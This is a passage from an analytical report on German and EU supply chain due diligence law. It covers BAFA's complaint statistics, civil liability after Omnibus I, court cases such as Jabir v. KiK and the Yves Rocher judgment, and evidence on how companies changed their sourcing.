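BAFA had received 557 complaints by mid-September 2025, according to another government reply, Deutscher Bundestag's *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2025). Of these, 76 per cent had nothing to do with duties under the Act or concerned companies outside its scope, which leaves about 134.

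| Period | Applications | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58 | 4 |
| 2024 | 130 | 155 |
| 1 January to 13 September 2025 | 94 | 116 |

Few applications concerned the places where European buyers' goods are made. Of the 282 applications, 140 concerned possible violations in Germany, 20 in the United States and 16 in the United Kingdom. Thirteen concerned China and ten India, while Bangladesh and Pakistan had one each. BAFA classified only six applications as involving textile and leather companies, though it recorded no sector for 109.

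The statistics do not break complaints down by supplier tier, so they do not show how many concerned indirect suppliers. A supplier's country is a poor proxy for its tier, because an indirect supplier can be in Germany and a direct one in Bangladesh.

By the end of August 2025, BAFA had opened reviews in 74 complaint cases and closed 46 of them. It had issued no order, fine or formal warning in any of them. Some companies may still have fixed problems as soon as BAFA asked about them, since BAFA describes its approach as cooperative and companies have little to lose by fixing problems early.

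*Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) gives newer figures. Between 1 January and 25 June 2026, BAFA received 137 applications, about twice the daily rate of 2025, and began 85 reviews. It closed three in the same period. One ended with official remarks to the company, one ended with a rejection, and BAFA discontinued the third without a decision on the merits.

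The same reply gives the only official figure that relates to supplier tiers. From January to May 2026, BAFA began 13 checks on its own initiative because of tips, and it lists indirect suppliers among their main subjects, along with risk analysis, prevention and remedy. The list covers all 13 checks together, so anywhere from 1 to 13 of them could have concerned indirect suppliers. In the same months, BAFA completed 40 checks prompted by a specific occasion, and 36 of them ended with official remarks. This suggests that BAFA often finds something to criticise when it follows specific leads, but the remarks are not public and BAFA does not name the companies in its yearly report.

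### What nobody has counted

Most complaints should go to companies rather than to BAFA, and no authority counts them. BAFA had 1,437 company reports in 2025 but did not review them. France does not yet have a supervisory authority that could collect such figures.

The best available evidence on company procedures comes from Brot für die Welt's *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, which draws on only 13 complaints to companies and eight to BAFA. The organisations behind the study had supported these complaints. Most companies answered fairly quickly. Some entered serious negotiations with local unions, and in one case the workers' situation improved. In the great majority of cases, as far as the complainants could tell, the measures were superficial and unsuitable for ending the abuse.

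One improvement in 13 is a low rate, but the sample is a poor guide to complaints in general. NGOs tend to take on hard cases, and the sample would miss a retailer that quietly gets a door unlocked after a weaver emails. The organisations also campaign for a stricter law. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Quantitative Ergebnisse der Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzgebung der Bundesregierung* (2025), the government cited studies, press reports and feedback from companies and NGOs as evidence of positive effects, but it left any systematic record of improvements to a later evaluation.

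### Lorry drivers, bananas and car parts

In 2023 lorry drivers went on strike twice at the Gräfenhausen motorway services in Germany because their employer, a haulier, had not paid them. The haulier was a subcontractor, so many of the companies whose goods the drivers carried had no contract with it. The German Act still applied, since transport is part of the supply chain according to CSR in Deutschland. Both strikes ended with payments to the drivers. According to Brot für die Welt, Gräfenhausen was the only publicly known case in which BAFA had secured a real improvement for the complainants.

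Gräfenhausen shows that the Act can help workers at an indirect supplier, but the drivers had advantages that a weaver lacks. They were in Germany, where reporters and unions could visit them. Their freight papers would normally name the sender and recipient of the goods, and they controlled the lorries. Because the drivers were on strike, it is hard to say how much of the result was due to BAFA.

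Oxfam and its partners complained in the same year about bananas and pineapples from Ecuador and Costa Rica. BAFA's list by country includes two applications concerning Ecuador and none concerning Costa Rica, probably because it records only one country per application. Another complaint in 2023 concerned car makers and forced labour in Xinjiang, China. This complaint is a good test of the law because the harm may be several contracts away from the car maker and workers can hardly complain openly.

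Neither complaint had led to an order by autumn 2025. BAFA had issued only one order under section 15 of the Act by then, to a transport and logistics company, after a check that included the company's complaints procedure. Brot für die Welt knew of no relief that BAFA had obtained in either case. Because BAFA does not name companies, the public cannot tell from its statistics whether it rejected the complaints, closed them with remarks or was still working on them.

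### Why weavers stay silent

A weaver can use a retailer's complaints procedure only if she knows that the retailer sells coats made from her cloth. The German Act does not oblige companies to disclose their suppliers, and the government does not publish a list of the companies the Act covers. In some of the cases in the study, workers had traced the supply chain themselves, but the company denied the connection without explanation, which left them with no effective channel for their complaint.

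Language is the next obstacle. Most of the company procedures in the study were not available in local languages, and some of the workers could barely read or write. In 2025 BAFA's online form was available in German, English, French and Spanish, which would not help a weaver who writes only Bengali or Urdu. The government replied that people who cannot read or write may also complain to BAFA, but did not explain how. An online form is also of little use to people without a private phone or internet access.

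Many workers also feared that if they gave their names they would lose their jobs at once and struggle to find work at another factory. They can avoid this by sending BAFA an anonymous tip, but they then lose the rights of a party to the case and BAFA does not communicate with them. Applicants must give BAFA their names. BAFA can black out parts of the file if there are grounds, but applicants have to trust it to do so. Members of parliament cited a case from April 2025 in which BAFA rejected a complaint by five Palestinians over alleged land theft in the West Bank because they had not submitted signed powers of attorney. The government did not comment on the case but replied that BAFA needs to know who its applicants are.

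The study proposes that BAFA accept a lawyer's assurance of the complainants' identity, or let unions and affected communities apply in their own right. Either change would keep the weaver's name out of a file the retailer might read. But a union could be easy to link to a particular mill, so the mill's owner might still guess who had spoken.

Distrust can also come from experience. A weaver who has watched managers coach her colleagues before an audit may assume that complaints made to a hotline advertised on the factory wall will reach the owner.

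Outside support seems to help affected people complain. According to the government, 53 of the 66 identified affected people who complained to BAFA in cases connected with the Act had visible support from a union or NGO. The government also put 231 anonymous complainants in the same category, but this cannot be right, because the total would be more than twice the roughly 134 complaints within the Act's scope. The anonymous figure probably includes tips that had nothing to do with the Act, and the other two figures could be wrong too.

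How much a retailer can conclude from receiving no complaints depends on how likely workers are to complain. Suppose a quarter of the mills in a district lock their exits, and weavers at one in ten of those mills would complain. Receiving no complaints then lowers the chance that the retailer's supplier locks its exits only from 25 to 23 per cent. If weavers at eight in ten would complain, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. We can't tell from BAFA's figures which assumption is closer to the truth, because they do not include harm that nobody reported.

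### Channels that workers help to run

After the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed a safety agreement for factories in Bangladesh. The agreement, which later became the International Accord, binds the brands and allows the unions to take them to arbitration. Independent engineers inspect the factories, and workers can complain to the Accord's own staff instead of to the factory owner or a buyer. Workers can therefore complain without knowing which brand ordered the clothes, and their unions help run the body that receives the complaints.

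The Accord's design addresses several of the reasons for silence, but that doesn't show how much harm the complaints channel reveals. Inspections, published results, commercial pressure and complaints were introduced together, so any of them could have made a factory safer. The Accord also began in garment factories, which are usually direct suppliers or close to it. Extending it to weaving mills would be simple in principle, but brands would have to know which mills they use.

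The two German cases with the clearest results fit the same pattern, because drivers at Gräfenhausen acted collectively and the one company complaint that improved conditions led to a real dialogue, but two cases are too few to confirm it. To test it fairly, researchers could give workers at some mills a complaints channel run with their union and workers at similar mills an ordinary company hotline, then compare the complaints with the findings of unannounced inspections.

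Both laws let companies share a complaints channel. The German Act lets them join an external procedure, and the Directive allows procedures that companies run jointly, through industry associations or under global framework agreements (agreements between a multinational company and international trade unions). If the twenty brands that buy from the mill shared one channel, a weaver would need only one address, and no brand could reject her complaint by denying that it bought the cloth.

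## Who is liable when an indirect partner causes the harm?

A complaint may get the mill's fire exits unlocked, but it does not help a weaver who has already been burned behind them. She needs money for treatment and lost wages, and the mill may have none. Civil liability rules determine whether she can claim it from the coat retailer, and they are separate from the fines and orders that authorities impose.

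### Fines for the state, damages for the victim

In public enforcement, an authority such as BAFA checks whether a company has done its due diligence, and any fine goes to the state. Under Article 25 of the Directive, supervisory authorities will also be able to order a company to provide remediation where appropriate. That could bring the weaver some money without a lawsuit, but the remedy must be proportionate to the company's breach and necessary to end it.

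For damages, the weaver has to sue, and she faces several hurdles:

- **Duty:** The retailer must have owed a duty to people at the mill, although it has never dealt with them.
- **Fault:** It must have fallen short of that duty, at least through carelessness.
- **Causation:** The failure must have led to her injury. If the mill would have locked the exit whatever the retailer did, her claim fails.
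- **Applicable law:** A European court may have to apply the law of the mill's country.
- **Time limits:** She must sue before the period set by the applicable law runs out.

### What German law leaves open

Under section 3(3) of the German Act, breaching the Act's duties creates no civil liability, but any liability that exists independently of the Act remains. In *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, a legal opinion for Oxfam Deutschland, Brunk (2026) explains that the legislature wanted the Act to leave companies' liability risks unchanged. So if the retailer ignores the weaver's complaint, BAFA can act, but the weaver cannot sue the retailer for breaching the Act.

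She could still try general tort law. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who creates a danger, or allows one to continue in their own area of responsibility, must take reasonable precautions to protect others. A company's responsibility normally ends with its own organisation, so the retailer would not normally be responsible for the night shift at the mill. Courts can make exceptions, for instance where a company controls the risk or profits from it.

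Lawyers disagree about whether the retailer owes a duty in tort if it knows about the locked exits and keeps buying. Some think that knowing, or deliberately looking away, can create a duty. Others reply that knowledge alone does not increase the danger. If the first view is right, a retailer that investigates the mill may acquire a duty in tort as well as one under the Act, which gives it another reason not to investigate.

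Scholars also disagree about whether the Act can influence tort law indirectly. A minority treats its due diligence duties as duties in tort, but the prevailing view rejects this because of section 3(3). Under a middle view, which Brunk has also put forward in a commentary on the Act, courts would first consider whether the company influenced the danger. If the retailer chose the mill and cut the weaving time, they could then use the Act's standards to decide how careful the retailer should have been.

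Section 11 of the Act makes it easier to bring a claim but does not create a new one. A person who alleges a violation of a particularly important right, such as the right to life, can authorise a German trade union or NGO to sue in its own name. The organisation must have a permanent presence and must not pursue such cases commercially or only temporarily. This would spare the weaver from running a lawsuit herself in a foreign language, thousands of kilometres away, but the union would have to meet the same legal requirements as she would.

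### Out of time in Dortmund

German tort law rarely applies to such cases anyway. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a tort claim. Victims of environmental damage, unlike a weaver injured in a fire, may instead choose the law of the country where the harmful act happened. Villagers poisoned by a tannery's waste water might therefore try to rely on German law, though it is disputed whether a German buyer's failure to supervise counts as the harmful act.

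The lawsuit over the Ali Enterprises factory fire in Karachi, *Jabir and others v. KiK*, failed because the claims were out of time under Pakistani law, which governed the case. In March 2015 a survivor and three bereaved parents sued KiK in the Regional Court of Dortmund for EUR 30,000 each. They argued that KiK, as the factory's main customer, shared responsibility for its fire safety. The court granted them legal aid in 2016 but dismissed the claims in January 2019 without deciding whether a buyer owes such a duty. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm refused legal aid for an appeal a few months later.

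The claimants had sued two and a half years after the fire. Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learns of the claim, so under German law they could have sued until the end of 2015. Section 11 would not have changed the result, because it concerns who may sue, not the time limit for suing. The families did receive some money outside the courts, because KiK agreed in 2016 to pay about USD 5 million under an arrangement brokered by the International Labour Organization.

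Workers at a mill two contracts away from the buyer would face the same time limit and probably need longer to find out whom to sue.

### Article 29 before and after Omnibus I

The original Article 29 of the 2024 Directive would have removed several of these hurdles (European Union, 2025, consolidated text). *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, or Omnibus I, changed it (European Union, 2026).

| Point | 2024 text | After Omnibus I |
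|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A company is liable for damage that results from its intentional or negligent failure to prevent or end harm | National law decides |
| Damage caused only by business partners | The company is not liable | National law decides |
| Compensation | Full, but no punitive damages | The same, if national law makes the company liable for a due diligence failure |
| Time limit | At least five years, which begin only after the breach has ended and the victim can know of it | Unchanged |
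| Evidence | A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible | Unchanged |
| Claims through unions and NGOs | Member states must allow them under reasonable conditions | National law decides |
| Claims governed by the law of a non-EU country | The liability rules apply regardless | National law decides |
| Use of audits, industry schemes or contract clauses | Does not rule out liability | Unchanged |

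The old exclusion for damage caused only by business partners was narrower than it sounds. If the retailer had done what the Directive required and the mill had still locked its exits, only the mill would have caused the damage. If the retailer had carelessly ignored a complaint, and an inspection would have got the exits opened, the retailer's failure would also have been a cause, at least on a natural reading. If such failures didn't count as causes, the exclusion would have removed most of the liability for failing to prevent harm, since somebody else usually does the immediate damage. A court could still have read "only" in a way that favoured companies more, but no court will now have to interpret it.

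Omnibus I kept the rule that when a company and an indirect partner cause damage together, each is liable for the whole amount, subject to national rules. The weaver could therefore collect the full amount from the retailer, but only if national law makes the retailer liable. The retailer would then have to recover the mill's share itself.

In Germany, the surviving right to full compensation may have little effect. If section 3(3) still applies to companies covered by the Directive, no court can hold them liable for breaching their due diligence duties, so the right never arises. Under the preamble to Omnibus I, member states should guarantee victims an effective remedy, and a claimant might argue that section 3(3) is incompatible with this. That argument is uncertain because EU legislators deliberately removed the liability rule and left the matter to national law.

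### Was the deletion justified?

The legislators' main reason for the deletion was subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves. Member states have different traditions in tort law, especially on whether organisations may sue for victims, and they can still adopt the deleted rules. France already has a liability rule, which Omnibus I does not require it to give up. The deletion was also part of a package meant to relieve companies, which would have faced a new kind of lawsuit while still learning what the Directive required of them.

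The Directive was supposed to create equal conditions for competitors. Omnibus I made the due diligence duties more uniform but removed the uniform rules on civil liability for breaching them. Two retailers that neglect the same mill in the same way could therefore face damages in one member state and none in another. A government that wants to attract company headquarters has little reason to make its liability rules stricter than those of other member states.

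Brunk thinks losing the rule on foreign law could be more serious than losing the liability rule itself. If Pakistani law governs the weaver's claim, the Directive's duties, the five-year time limit and the rule on disclosing evidence do not apply to it. Companies may suffer too, because they must follow the Directive while guessing what foreign tort law requires. He advises Germany to create a liability rule that applies whatever law would otherwise govern, and thinks simply deleting section 3(3) would probably have much the same effect on the question of foreign law. Oxfam Deutschland, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns for strict supply chain rules, but the Dortmund case shows that the point about foreign law does not depend on Oxfam's politics.

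Subsidiarity is a reasonable argument for letting each country define fault and damage in its own way. It is less convincing on whether foreign law should govern these claims, because an EU regulation, Rome II, already applies the law of the mill's country to them.

### The first damages in France

The French law, in article L. 225-102-2 of the Commercial Code, requires a company that breaches its vigilance duties to compensate for the harm it could have avoided by performing them. The Constitutional Council held in 2017 that liability requires a direct causal link between the breach and the damage, and that the rule does not make companies liable for the acts of others.

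The Paris court first awarded damages under this rule on 12 March 2026. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), the French parent company of the Rocher cosmetics group bought 51 per cent of a Turkish cosmetics business in 2012. The founder's two sons kept the rest and continued to run it. In early 2018 the trade union Petrol-İş recruited 157 of the 379 workers at the factory in Gebze, and by September the company had dismissed more than 132 union members. Turkish labour inspectors described this as anti-union repression.

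The parent sent auditors in July 2018. In March 2019 the subsidiary signed a settlement covering 126 dismissed workers, but it continued to dismiss union members. In 2022 two French NGOs, the union and some of the former workers sued the parent. More workers joined later, bringing their number to 81. After the corporate group sold the Turkish business in 2024, the plaintiffs dropped their demand for a better vigilance plan and pursued only damages.

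The parent argued that Turkish law applied and that its two-year time limit had expired. The court applied French law because the French Parliament had intended the vigilance rules to be mandatory wherever the harm occurred. It noted that the proposed Omnibus would not prevent member states from keeping such rules. French law allows five years, and the court counted them from June 2020, when the parent published its plans for 2017 and 2018, because the workers could not have checked whether the plans were adequate before then. A company that publishes its plan late may therefore extend the time in which victims can sue.

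The settlement helped the parent more. Of the 81 workers, 72 had accepted it and waived further claims against the subsidiary. The court held that the parent could rely on the waiver even though it had not signed the agreement, so only nine claims remained.

### Fault and causation in the Yves Rocher judgment

The parent was at fault because the risk maps in both plans assessed suppliers and purchasing but left out risks at the group's own subsidiaries. It replied that it had started where it had the least visibility and considered the risks greatest. The court accepted that a company may rank its risks, but not that it may leave an entire category unexamined. A code of conduct and later corrective measures could not make up for this omission.

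On causation, the court first considered what the parent knew. Before the purchase, the consultancy Mercer had told it that Turkish companies tended to resist unions, and had named Petrol-İş as the union likely to negotiate. Reports from the International Labour Organization described attacks on trade unionists in Turkey. In emails from April 2018, managers worried that the union could raise labour costs by 40 per cent. The parent had also boasted of intervening from June 2018, which showed that it could. The court concluded that the parent would have prevented the dismissals if it had taken the risk seriously, and rejected its argument that a better plan would at most have improved the workers' chances.

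Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen report in *The Yves Rocher Judgment* that legal scholars have substantially criticized this reasoning. The reasoning comes close to presuming that a defective plan caused whatever harm followed, and it treats the parent's efforts to repair the damage as proof that the parent could have prevented it. Companies might then hesitate to help repair damage, although Bright and colleagues say they should not.

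The dates also weaken part of the reasoning for one of the six workers who won. He lost his job on 23 March 2018, before the parent's managers heard about the union and more than six weeks before the shareholders' meeting that received the 2017 plan. His case rests mainly on the warnings from 2012 and the international reports. The other five were dismissed in 2019, after the parent's own audit had described anti-union practices, so it is easy to believe that the parent could have protected them.

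Each of the six received EUR 8,000: EUR 5,000 for the violation of their union rights and EUR 3,000 for the loss of their jobs. The press release of the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris calls EUR 8,000 an overall sum, but the judgment awards it to each worker. Of the other three claimants, one already had a Turkish judgment in his favour and two had submitted no account of how they were dismissed. The union received EUR 40,000 and the NGOs one euro each, so the parent had to pay EUR 88,002 in damages, plus legal costs. The men had asked for EUR 45,000 each and the women for EUR 70,000 each. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes the compensation as very limited.

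The award was enforceable at once, but it is a first-instance decision that a higher court could overturn. Bright and colleagues, writing on 1 August 2026, do not mention an appeal.

### If the workers had been at the mill

The Turkish factory belonged to a company that the French parent controlled, so the parent's plan had to cover it. If the Lyon retailer left weaving out of its risk map and a fire then injured weavers behind locked exits, the weavers would first have to show that the retailer's plan should have covered the mill. It is still unsettled whether an established commercial relationship can include an indirect supplier like the mill.

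Causation would also be harder to prove. The Rocher parent had access to its subsidiary's managers and could replace them. A retailer that buys most of a mill's cloth would struggle to deny that it could have got the exits opened, but a minor customer could truthfully say that the mill would have ignored it.

The French legal concept of loss of a chance might suit such cases better. If proper vigilance would have given the weaver a one in five chance of escaping injury, and her damage came to EUR 50,000, she would receive EUR 10,000. The Rocher parent raised this idea to limit what it owed, but it may be the most realistic way for victims at distant suppliers to get any compensation. The chance would be difficult to quantify.

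The ruling on the settlement could also hurt the weavers. If the mill paid each of them a small sum in return for a broad waiver, the retailer might escape liability for the same injury without paying anything.

### A ship sold for scrap

The English case *Begum v. Maran* shows how a court might hold a company liable for harm on the far side of an intermediary without any due diligence law. In 2018 Khalil Mollah fell to his death while breaking up an oil tanker on a beach at Chattogram in Bangladesh. Maran (UK), a London shipping company, had been involved in managing the tanker and arranging its sale. The buyer was an intermediary that paid cash for old ships and resold them to breaking yards. Maran had no contract with the yard or Mollah, but his widow, Hamida Begum, sued it in England for negligence.

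Maran asked the courts to throw the claim out before trial. In March 2021 the Court of Appeal refused, because it was at least arguable that the company owed Mollah a duty of care. English law does not usually hold one party responsible for another's actions, but it makes an exception for someone who creates a danger that the other then sets off. The price indicated that the tanker would go to a yard in South Asia where working conditions were notoriously dangerous. The sale contract required the buyer to choose a yard with good safety practices, but the court regarded the clause as worthless because both sides knew the buyer would ignore it.

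The court allowed the claim to go ahead without deciding whether Maran was liable, and left open whether the claim was too late under Bangladeshi law. Still, the claim got further on the question of duty than the one in Dortmund, and Brunk thinks recent English cases make liability at the head of a chain more likely under common law than under German law.

The argument applies only partly to coats, because an order for coats is harmless in itself, while a tanker is dangerous to anyone who has to cut it up on a beach. A weaver would have a better case if the retailer had set a price or deadline that it knew only unsafe mills could meet, and had protected itself with a safety clause that nobody expected the garment maker to enforce. She would need the retailer's internal emails to prove this.

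## How did companies change after the German Act took effect?

Many German companies changed after the Act took effect in January 2023, even though they faced almost no risk of a lawsuit over it and, in practice, little risk of a fine. Most of the evidence on how they changed comes from surveys in which companies describe themselves, and most of the organisations behind the surveys had already taken a position for or against the Act. Companies' reports to BAFA, customs records, and the accounts of workers who complained are the few sources that show more directly what companies did.

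### Staff, systems and software

The UN Global Compact Network Germany, a business network for sustainability, examined 313 company reports to BAFA from the first reporting period. According to Haufe's *Erstmals 313 Berichte ausgewertet*, 97 to 98 per cent of the companies reported having the required risk management, policy statement and complaints procedure. In the government's 2020 survey, before the law existed, only 13 to 17 per cent met the basic requirements. The figures are not directly comparable because the first is based on what companies said they had set up and the second on whether they did enough. However, this difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

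*Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (Schufft, 2026) draws on 21 interviews with people from trade unions, companies, associations and NGOs. Germanwatch and Misereor, which want a strong law, published the study. According to the study, many companies appointed their first human rights officer, who reports directly to senior management. Sustainability departments had often wanted to act before but lacked the authority. Even some large companies had no central record of whom they bought from. Companies need such a record to work on deeper tiers, since a retailer has to know who its garment makers are before it can ask them about their mills.

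The consultancy Systain found that a third of the companies whose reports it analysed relied mainly on automated software for their risk analysis. Software can do the first, abstract step of the analysis well, though it cannot find out whether a particular factory locks its doors, so Schufft goes too far in taking this reliance as a sign that the companies did not examine their risks seriously. More worryingly, Systain also found that over 80 per cent of the companies reported no violations at direct suppliers, and that at least a quarter of those reporting in mid-2024 had not yet taken any preventive measures.

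The Global Compact study found a similar pattern when companies assessed themselves. While 62 per cent of companies identified risks at direct suppliers, 47 per cent reported no priority risks in their own operations. Some of them may have safe workplaces. But companies that reported no priority risks of their own often gave priority to workplace safety and fair pay at their suppliers, and self-reported data cannot show whether they had examined their own operations as closely.

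### Questionnaires

Gesamtmetall, the employers' federation for the metal and electrical industry, surveyed companies in its industry from 10 to 26 May 2023, when the Act applied only to those with at least 3,000 employees in Germany. According to the German parliament's research service, 70 per cent of small companies and 86 per cent of medium-sized ones said the Act affected them, for example because customers asked them for proof (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025). Medium-sized companies put the cost at about EUR 69,000 a year and small ones at almost EUR 30,000. In a survey by the industry federation BDI, 88 per cent of the companies outside the Act's scope reported a high or very high extra workload (BDI, 2024).

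Both federations represent companies that wanted less regulation, and an "affected" company might have received one form or fifty. But the pattern fits BAFA's objection, in its guidance, that large companies were sending the same form to all their suppliers. It also fits a 2024 survey by a regional chamber of commerce, in which small companies spent about four times as much extra time per employee as large ones. That survey covered the Act and the EU's sustainability reporting rules together, so it cannot show how much of the time was due to the Act.

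Companies often used questionnaires before 2023. An expert from a business network told Schufft that the Act led companies to set priorities, visit production sites and check suppliers' answers, which often had little to do with reality. But an adviser at the Helpdesk on Business and Human Rights said that passing responsibility to suppliers and ticking boxes were still very widespread. Both statements can be true if some companies moved beyond questionnaires while others only sent more of them. None of the surveys shows how many companies did each.

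### Fewer suppliers and fewer countries

Companies can also reduce their risk by buying from fewer suppliers or from safer countries. Gesamtmetall, BDI, the chambers of commerce (Seller and Upmeier, 2023) and the German Economic Institute (IW) each surveyed businesses about this. IW, which business associations and companies finance, covered the subject in its news service, iwd.

| Survey | When | What companies answered |
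|---|---|---|
| Gesamtmetall, cited by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages | May 2023 | About 13 per cent of affected companies had left particular countries or planned to; 54 per cent saw their supply chains become less diversified or resilient |
| Seller and Upmeier | June 2023 | Just under a quarter of large companies reported withdrawals or terminations |
| BDI | February 2024 | 24 per cent of covered companies avoided suppliers that are hard to check and kept supplier numbers low; 14 per cent were considering leaving high-risk countries |
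| iwd | After the Act took effect | About 13 per cent had ordered more from countries with safe and good working conditions |

The surveys measured different things. Gesamtmetall counted companies that had left a country together with those that planned to, and BDI's 14 per cent were only considering leaving. The IW survey covered a step companies had already taken, but a retailer that moves some of its orders from Bangladesh to Portugal has not necessarily left Bangladesh.

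Attitudes in such surveys also depend on who asks. In BDI's survey, 90 per cent called the Act's bureaucratic burden high or very high. BMZ's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), a development ministry fact sheet, cites a survey by the JARO Institute, which works on sustainable purchasing. In that survey, only 8 per cent saw a need to reduce the due diligence duties. A purchasing manager could give both answers, because she may dislike the forms and still think her company should check for child labour.

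Companies were also changing their suppliers for other reasons. In July 2022, before the Act applied, the ifo Institute, a largely publicly funded research institute, surveyed more than 4,000 manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers. Aksoy, Baur and colleagues (2022) report in *Wie reagieren Unternehmen auf Lieferkettenstörungen?* that almost 90 per cent of the industrial companies had changed their purchasing after supply disruptions, and 65 per cent had diversified their suppliers. Half of the manufacturers planned to add suppliers within a year. If the Act pushed companies towards fewer suppliers, it did so when many were trying to add them.

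Withdrawal from China is just as hard to attribute to the Act. The share of manufacturers that depended on important Chinese inputs fell from 46 per cent in February 2022 to 37 per cent two years later, according to the ifo Institute's *Fewer German Companies Dependent On China* (2024). Many companies had geopolitical reasons to reduce this dependence regardless of the Act. By June 2025, US tariffs were hurting more than 60 per cent of the manufacturers in another ifo survey (Baur, Flach and Link, *Die deutsche Industrie im Strudel der US-Handelspolitik*, 2025), so sourcing data from that year will be even harder to interpret.

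### What import data show

According to iwd (2025), the IW's news service, total German goods imports fell by about 10 per cent in 2023, the Act's first year, and those from the least developed countries fell by about 22 per cent. They recovered in 2024, which iwd thinks may reflect doubts about whether the Act would survive. This explanation is weak because the Act covered more companies from January 2024. If the Act had caused the fall, imports from poor countries would probably have stayed low at least until the political debate made repeal seem likely. Separating the Act's effect from that of weak German demand would require comparing German imports with those of a similar country that had no such law.

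Clothing imports raise the same problem. IW (2024) used them to argue that the Act had harmed producers in countries with weak enforcement of labour standards. But when the IW's own news service reported that clothing imports from Tunisia and Morocco grew in 2023, it pointed to fairly low wages, short distances and free trade with the EU.

*The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the publicly funded Halle Institute for Economic Research, makes a better comparison using an event before the Act. In June 2020, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported on a confidential government paper under which the planned law would have applied to every company with at least 500 employees in Germany. Companies just above that size then expected to be covered, while those just below did not.

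The study compared 330 importers with 500 to 600 employees and 299 importers with 400 to 499, using German customs records for 2019 and 2020. The records show the product, its value and its country of origin, but not the supplier. Koetter and colleagues took risk scores for each industry in each country from a commercial database of incidents. They tested whether, in the half-year after the leak, the larger companies bought less from high-risk industries than the smaller ones did, relative to their earlier purchases and to their purchases from safer sources.

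They found the following:

- The average value of imports from high-risk sources fell by up to 23 per cent. With a less detailed set of controls, the fall was about 13 per cent and only weakly significant.
- The chance that a company bought a given product from a high-risk source at all fell by about 3.5 percentage points.
- Companies that went on buying from a high-risk source did not measurably reduce their orders.
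- Companies' total high-risk imports did not fall by a statistically significant amount, except among clients of the four largest accounting firms, where the fall was about 19 per cent and again only weakly significant.

The first figure is slightly too high because the paper treats the model's coefficient as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 21 per cent.

Some companies seem to have dropped high-risk sources instead of trying to improve them. Company size may help explain this. Companies with fewer than 1,000 employees bought an average of EUR 375,000 a year from high-risk sources, compared with EUR 22 million for larger ones. The smaller buyers have little influence over a foreign factory, and leaving costs them less. The journal version, *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues, 2026), finds the effect mainly among profitable companies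 that already had several suppliers for the same product, which makes sense because they could buy elsewhere.

The design deals fairly well with the pandemic. Companies of similar size faced similar conditions, and the model removes the effect of any shock that hit all importers of a product from the same country, such as a factory lockdown in Bangladesh. The war in Ukraine and the later tariffs cannot affect data that end in 2020. The short period covered by the data is a bigger weakness, because a company that postponed an order for a few months would look the same as one that had left.

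The study also examines a version of the law that never took effect. In early 2021 the government raised the planned threshold to 1,000 employees, so few of these importers are likely to have come under the Act. The study therefore shows how companies reacted to the prospect of the law, but not what covered companies did once they had staff, guidance and a complaints procedure. Researchers could apply the same method to the Act's actual thresholds, although war and inflation would again be a problem in data from 2023.

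A research review cited by the Bundestag's research service found that France's 2017 law had strengthened internal processes, especially at companies that had done little voluntarily. This does not show whether French companies changed their suppliers.

### Withdrawals after a complaint

Some companies tried to solve the problem before they dropped a supplier, as the Act intends. Haufe's *Brandschutz, Lohnbetrug, Beschwerdeverfahren* describes how the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim found illegally long working hours at a supplier in 2023 and agreed a plan to correct them. A second audit in 2024 showed that the supplier had done nothing, and the company ended the relationship.

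In Honduras, small farmers had lost land to large palm oil companies, at least one of which is suspected of involvement in attacks on them. After farmers and residents reported a supplier under the Act, a large German chemical company, two food manufacturers and others stopped buying its palm oil, according to Schufft. The people affected had asked for this withdrawal, so it cannot be counted as over-compliance. In a survey, however, it would look the same as a retailer's decision to leave a country because checking factories there was too much trouble.

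Schufft also presumes a link between the Act and a German car maker's closure of its Xinjiang plant nearly a year and a half after a complaint to BAFA. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a company can have several reasons for closing a plant.

There is some evidence that companies harm the people the Act is meant to protect when they leave a region. The German Institute for Human Rights, quoted by the research service, found that companies had hurt local workers and communities by withdrawing from whole regions.

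### Work beyond the first tier

The clearest figures on indirect suppliers come from the same Global Compact study. Among 254 companies that described cases in their reports, 33 disclosed violations at indirect suppliers, and 27 of these had received complaints. None had discovered such a violation through internal checks alone. This fits the law's design, but it also means that the new risk management systems found almost nothing beyond direct suppliers without outside help.

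With that help, companies could sometimes get results quickly. Schufft describes a lorry driver whose employer owed him four months' wages. One of the hauliers responsible refused to pay even after the German trade union federation intervened, but paid promptly once the driver complained to customers covered by the Act. Little else changed in between, which is good evidence that the complaint led to the payment. But hauliers are easier to pressure than cotton farms, because they often depend on a few large customers that can find another haulier within days.

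Joint work further up the chain is rarer. Several German energy companies took part in an industry dialogue about bauxite mining in Guinea, where mining for the aluminium industry has destroyed farmland and polluted drinking water. They contacted the affected communities, and the dialogue pays for a local office that represents civil society organisations. The companies were still preparing measures to restore land when Schufft wrote, and he doubts that these will go ahead if Germany narrows the Act's scope, because several of the companies would then have no duty to continue.

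Workers and unions in producer countries mostly describe a change in how companies treat them:

- In Ecuador and Costa Rica, unions complained to four German supermarket chains about pay and pesticides on banana plantations. Two chains entered negotiations. One supplier paid workers the wages it had withheld, and another stopped using labour brokers. Conditions also improved at suppliers of a third chain.
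- In Bangladesh, wage payments improved and overtime fell after a union complained to BAFA about an online retailer and a furniture group, but the improvements remained isolated.
- In Pakistan, union representatives say they now sit at a table with German companies for the first time. But one of the unions also complained about a German textile discounter after mass dismissals of its members at a supplier, and the company refused to take responsibility.

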